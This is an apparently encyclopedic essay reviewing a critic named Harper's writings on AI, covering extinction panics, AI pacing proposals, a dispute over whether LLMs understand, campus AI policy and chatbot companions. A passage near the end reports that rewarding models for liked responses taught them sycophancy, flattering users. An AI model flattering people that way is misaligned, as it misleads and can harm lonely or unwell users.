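
Harper's essay lists extinction panics in early nineteenth-century England, in the 1920s, at several points in the Cold War, in the 1960s and 1970s, and now. Only the first two and the present one are about a century apart, so the pattern is less regular than the headline suggests in saying that the panic returns every hundred years, "right on schedule".

Newspaper editors usually write the headlines, and Harper's own explanation does not require panics to recur on a schedule. He says they follow rapid change, which can come at any time. This is more plausible than a fixed schedule but harder to test, because some technology is always changing quickly and a historian can find gloomy quotations from almost any decade. Harper also remarks that nearly every generation expected to be the last, which makes it even harder to say what set the 1920s apart. To show that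 pessimism rose and fell as he describes, he would need to measure it over time, for example by counting how often newspapers discussed human extinction.

### People who warn about AI and propose action

Many of the people who warn about AI do not think that disaster is certain. Hinton, in the remark that Harper quotes, talks about finding a way to make sure that machines smarter than people still do beneficial things. A more detailed example came almost three years after Harper's essay, in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a sequel to a September essay. The September essay had called for a slowdown in AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

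In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. This is very close to Harper's view that nobody should treat the future as settled. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. He also proposed five principles for legislation, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each of the five.

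People who are more worried than Amodei propose more action. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international agreement with China. His support for such an agreement suggests that he does not believe humanity is beyond redemption.

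Harper has a good reply about Amodei, who is the kind of executive he had in mind when he warned against leaving large public questions to private business. A voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Amodei also calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Harper could read this as the old belief that people are too competitive to stop. But Amodei may only be judging what particular governments are likely to do, and he also believes that companies can build AI safely. Lifland expects more danger from AI than Amodei does, but he has more faith in human cooperation in this dispute, since he thinks a pause is worth attempting.

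## Criticism of chatbots and of AI in education and personal life

On June 6, 2025, The Atlantic published Harper's essay *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. The essay is about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on very large amounts of text. Harper argued that the companies that make these systems describe them misleadingly, and that people who believe the descriptions can come to harm.

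### The June 2025 essay

Harper began his essay with a letter that Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". Butler warned that machines were gaining ground on people and that people were becoming their servants. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* quotes his remedy, which was to destroy every machine. Butler also asked what creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth, but Harper's essay is closer to Butler's complaint about servitude.

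After Butler, Harper turned to two new books, *Empire of AI* by the reporter Karen Hao and *The AI Con* by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Hao spoke to OpenAI's leaders and scientists and to workers around the world, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Harper's essay also covers the exploitation of workers who have to screen traumatic material so that companies can train their models. Bender and Hanna argue that AI is often less capable than its promoters suggest, according to Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con*. They also explain that chatbots are so convincing because people are used to language coming from other people and automatically imagine a mind behind it.

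Harper wrote that both books suggest "the foundation of the AI industry is a scam", a line quoted in Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent*. He granted that the technology was remarkable and might transform the world, perhaps for the better. He thought the scam was selling it as a new kind of thinking machine that would soon have feelings as well. He wrote that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". They write by making "statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next.

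He directed this at three executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that users felt they were talking to a thoughtful person, Amodei predicted AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the goal was models that understand the world. Harper found the same conceptual error in all three statements, but only Hassabis was talking about understanding. Altman's account of users' impressions and Amodei's prediction about ability could both be true of a machine that understands nothing.

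Harper ended the essay hopefully. In the closing passage, excerpted in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, he cited an April 2025 Pew Research Center study which found that 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better. He called the public's suspicion "something to build on". The figures are awkward for his argument that people need to understand AI better, because those who know most about it are also the most hopeful. Harper could attribute the experts' optimism to their careers, but the survey results alone cannot show whether learning how LLMs work makes people more cautious.

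### Kelsey Piper's rebuttal

The journalist Kelsey Piper criticized the essay in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in 2026. She objected mainly that Harper had described only the first stage of training and mistaken it for the whole process.

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers compare those probabilities with the token that actually came next in an enormous collection of text. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 20 percent gives a penalty of 1.61, and 80 percent gives 0.22. Training changes the numbers inside the model to lower the average penalty. This process, called next-token prediction, produces a "base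 model", which continues whatever text a user types.

Piper installed an old base model, OpenAI's GPT-2, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the text as if it were part of a longer sentence, about someone who was "the first president ever to resign under fire" and entered Congress in 1887, without naming a president. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 wrote a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents.

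Chatbots behave differently because developers train them further. In instruction tuning, they train the model to do what a prompt asks, typically with examples of requests and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, people or automated graders score them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When Piper asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a poem, it wrote one and correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes, although the meter was poor. She concluded that Harper's description was simply false of systems like ChatGPT. She called it "highbrow misinformation", the philosopher Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely strictly false but mislead educated readers.

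Using GPT-2 makes the contrast look larger than it is. The model dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and Piper admitted that it was a very weak predictor. A large base model can answer many questions without tuning if the user sets them out like an exam paper, so her comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of size. Her argument that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request is weaker still. This ability seems odd for a machine that picks likely words, but surprising text is likely after a user has asked for it.

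A reader replied under the article that Harper was right, because LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage and tuning only shifts the probabilities. The reader is correct that a tuned chatbot still produces text by calculating probabilities, picking a token, adding it to the text and starting again. But tuning changes what the probabilities mean. In a base model, they estimate what a human author would have written next. After reinforcement learning, they also reflect which responses earned high scores, and there may be no human text for the model to match. "Guesses" is therefore a poor word for what a modern chatbot does, though it fits GPT-2.

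Programmers had raised the same point within days of the essay. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter wrote that training on internet text alone "gives you GPT2", and that people paid to write and rate answers had shaped the chatbots' responses. Unlike Piper, this commenter thought the correction left the substance of Harper's article intact. The correction doesn't affect his warning about chatbot companions, but it does undermine his statement about how the systems write. *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy*, an admiring blog post that quotes the essay at length, describes the technology more crudely than Harper did, as "merely a database", although an LLM does not work by looking up stored documents.

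### What the models can do, and whether they understand

Piper also cited her own experience with Claude Code, a version of Claude that can operate a computer. It had installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes while also modifying a video game. When the game crashed, she told it there was a screenshot on her desktop, and it found the screenshot, read the error message and fixed the problem. She thought it was obtuse to deny that such a system was smart in any recognizably human sense.

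Her list of what Claude can do includes long tasks that require judgment without supervision, and tasks in which it has to notice its own mistakes and change course. Producing text one token at a time evidently does not prevent such work, just as typing a program one character at a time does not limit the thought a programmer puts into each character.

The blogger benthams argues in *"The AI Con" Con* that such evidence disproves Bender and Hanna's book, since LLMs can take over large parts of coding and almost instantly finish tasks that take people hours. The evidence does refute any general claim that these systems are useless, but the book's complaints about how companies treat workers do not depend on that claim.

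The reader who defended Harper under Piper's article had a worse experience with Claude. It introduced several bugs when asked to add a major feature to a software project, and the subtler ones took so long to find that using it saved no time overall. A single example, whether this project or the repaired video game, cannot show how well such systems work in general.

Piper advised readers to expect Claude to do what a very smart, very motivated person would do on almost any computer task. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives a reason for caution. People who are good at one kind of problem are often good at similar ones, but AI systems can do excellent work on some problems and fail unexpectedly on others much like them. In 2025, Apple researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on word problems when irrelevant details were added, such as a remark that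 five of the kiwis a man picked over three days were rather small. Those models are old now, and the result does not show how newer ones would do on the same problems.

Whether LLMs understand anything depends on what "understand" means. If it means being able to use an idea correctly in new situations, Claude's repair of the game is some evidence that it understands computer code, and the kiwi problem shows how patchy a model's understanding can be. If it requires conscious experience, neither successful work nor the details of training can establish whether LLMs understand. Harper did not choose between these meanings. His "cannot, and will not" also covers every future LLM, and a description of how LLMs choose words is not enough to support a claim that broad.

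Today in Tabs, a newsletter on Harper's side of this argument, objects to calling LLMs black boxes, since the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working LLM in 200 lines of code. Those lines specify how the model calculates but do not explain what it has learned, which is stored in numbers set during training.

According to Piper, Harper kept promoting the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. The essay cannot rebut that claim, because an employer who wants a report or a computer program need not care whether the system that wrote it understands anything, only whether the work is good enough.

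### AI in colleges

Harper first wrote about AI in colleges as an optimist. For *ChatGPT Doesn't Have to Ruin College* (October 2024), he spent two days at Haverford, his old college, and Bryn Mawr. Both colleges have honor codes. Students promise not to cheat, and professors trust them. Haverford students take exams without supervision, sometimes in their dorm rooms. Harper spoke to dozens of them, and not one thought AI cheating was a substantial problem there. The honor council had heard only one AI case in the previous year.

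Harper concluded that the challenge was "not primarily technological but cultural and economic". In his view, students resist ChatGPT when a college persuades them every day that reading and writing are worth doing, and persuading them takes money. Haverford has small classes, professors with time to talk and a well-staffed writing center. A single mother doing homework between shifts may have none of these. The plagiarism expert Sarah Eaton told Harper that ChatGPT was "a poor person's tutor". Money was not enough, however, since at Middlebury, another wealthy college, 65 percent of survey respondents admitted to breaking the honor code.

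The evidence from Haverford was thin. Students had little reason to tell a visiting journalist that their classmates cheated. A member of the honor council said that AI use was hard to prove, so one case a year may not mean that cheating was rare. A senior told Harper that the honor code was working for now but might not be in two years, as ChatGPT improved.

Harper had changed course by September 2025, when *The Atlantic* published his essay *The Question All Colleges Should Ask Themselves About AI*, a few months after he left Bates. The essay also circulated as *Why AI Chatbots and Liberal Arts Education Cannot Coexist*. By then he thought cheating with AI was rampant at every type of college, with a few exceptions. He wanted colleges to ask how they could limit unauthorized AI use, and ideally abolish it, even if the measures sounded extreme.

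Harper's own proposals were extreme. He argued that small, selective private colleges should remove Wi-Fi, return to wired connections and ban laptops and smartphones on campus. Students would write on digital typewriters, which only do word processing, and use the internet only in designated labs. Colleges could require students to live on campus, with financial aid for those who needed it, so that they could not use AI undetected at home. *Are Humanists All Like This?* (2025), a critical blog post by a faculty member, adds that he favored heavy penalties, including expulsion, and wanted human helpers to replace AI in arrangements for neurodiverse students.

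In 2024 Harper relied on trust, and a former president of Haverford told him that the urge to watch students came partly from professors' fear of becoming irrelevant. A year later Harper wanted to control the whole campus. But he seems to have still believed what he wrote in 2024, that a literature class without long take-home essays is not a literature class. Many professors respond to chatbots by replacing such essays with short handwritten exams. A campus with typewriters and no Wi-Fi would let students keep writing long papers without a chatbot at hand. He still wanted students to learn to use AI, which the labs would teach.

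Orzel, who teaches science at Union College, objected in *The Problem of the Bag of Words Is Not Evenly Distributed* that teaching problems are local. He pointed out that students in his field have been able to find homework answers online for decades. He argued that each professor should decide how to deal with AI, and that a campus-wide rule would violate academic freedom. Harper had also appealed to academic freedom at Bates when he opposed a required course on race and power in every major. But one professor's classroom ban does nothing about papers that students write in their rooms, where Harper thinks the cheating happens.

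Demian Hommel, a geographer at Oregon State University, replied in Faculty Focus that an assignment a chatbot can complete is a bad assignment. Hommel would grade outlines, drafts and short oral defenses as well as the finished paper. Hommel also warned that students who depend on screen readers, captions or speech-to-text software could not take part on a campus without devices. This is a serious problem for a total ban, though a college could make exceptions. Hommel's plan needs smaller classes and more teaching staff, which Harper had credited for Haverford's success and thought most colleges could not afford.

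California State University, which has 23 campuses, took a different approach and signed a $16.9 million agreement with OpenAI in January 2025 to give ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of students and employees, Deseret News (2026) reported. Harper's plan was not meant for a system of that size. Princeton is a closer test because it is rich, selective and proud of its traditions. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly laments that the university has abandoned its century-old honor code, and suggests that students had become afraid of ostracism if they reported one another. If so, AI added new ways to cheat to a system that was already weakening. That supports Harper's loss of faith in honor codes, but it does not show that removing the Wi-Fi would work better.

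### AI friends, therapists and dating assistants

Harper wrote about AI in private life before he made his argument about understanding. In *The Big AI Risk Not Enough People Are Seeing*, an *Atlantic* essay of May 2024, he discussed a suggestion by Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, that people's AI assistants might one day date each other to find good matches. He worried about technology that makes people less human by taking over things they should do for themselves.

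In the June 2025 essay, Harper extended this criticism to chatbots as therapists and friends. He wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had first promised that Facebook would help human friendship flourish and was now offering AI friends to replace the ones people had lost. The roboticist Tony Prescott had suggested that lonely people might benefit from companionship that was "stimulating and personalised". Harper answered that the point of friendship is that it is not personalized, since friends have their own needs and moods and have to make allowances for each other.

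His most alarming cases came from a *Rolling Stone* article about people who believed their chatbot was a god or had revealed that they were prophets. One teacher said ChatGPT had called her partner "spiral starchild" and moved him to tears. Harper presented these delusions as a danger of "AI illiteracy", meaning ignorance of what LLMs are. A few stories cannot show how often this happens, or whether the chatbot caused the delusion or only gave it a subject. Ignorance may not be the main cause either. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion had a master's degree in machine learning and had still asked a model whether turning it off would hurt it.

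The later stages of training, which Harper left out, provide a better explanation. When developers reward a model for responses that people like, it can learn to flatter them. In the spring of 2025, Altman admitted that recent updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A person who knows exactly how an LLM works can still enjoy constant agreement, and someone who is lonely or unwell may find it hard to give up. Piper's fuller description of training would have helped Harper here, because it shows how a company's choices can make a chatbot harmful to vulnerable people.

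### The 2026 essay on sin

A year later Harper put much less weight on what machines can do. In *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*, published on June 2, 2026, he wrote that he kept reaching for the word "sin", although it embarrassed him. He applied it to companies that market digital girlfriends to the young and robot companions to the old, and to a billionaire's plan to sell intelligence like water or electricity.

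Harper noticed that the critics who best expressed his unease were Christians. They included Pope Leo, who had just issued an encyclical on AI; the theologian Carl Trueman; Ivan Illich, a Catholic critic of modern institutions; and Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox writer whose book *Against the Machine* Harper had reviewed. Secular critics, he wrote, focus on measurable harms such as pollution, surveillance and lost jobs, which he called arguably the most pressing problems with AI. But he argued that even without them, AI would still unsettle ideas of human dignity and threaten to take over the most interesting parts of life.

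Harper borrowed the term "remainder humanism" from the NYU scholar Leif Weatherby for the habit of defining humans by whatever machines cannot yet do, which leaves less to defend with every advance. Christians can avoid this habit because they believe that God made humans in his image. For them, Harper wrote, "what the robots can or cannot do is in some sense irrelevant". He described himself as a not especially observant Presbyterian and did not ask readers to become religious, but he insisted that they must believe in some universal human nature that needs protection from technology.

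Harper did not mention Piper in the essay, but his new position avoids most of her criticism. In 2025 he had set humans apart from LLMs by saying that LLMs could not think or understand, which was itself a kind of remainder humanism. In 2026 he could accept all of Piper's examples and still object to digital girlfriends. But his objection now depends on a premise that many readers will reject, since he did not explain what human nature is in terms that a secular reader could use. Such readers may not need that premise, because they can object to an AI girlfriend on the ground that the company profits by keeping a lonely person lonely.

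*AI Is Not the Sin. It Is What Sin Optimizes Through* (2026), a blogger's reply published the same day, makes roughly that argument. The blogger agreed that "sin" was the right word but attributed the sin to capital, which uses AI to make money from loneliness and from other people's writing. Harper's own examples are mostly of companies selling things, so the two largely agree about those. They would differ over a case that neither discusses, in which a charity gives an isolated old man a companion robot that makes no profit and isn't designed to keep him hooked. The blogger could accept the robot if it helped him back into the company of other people. Harper's view of friendship implies that something would still be wrong if the robot replaced a friend, even if the old man was happier with it.
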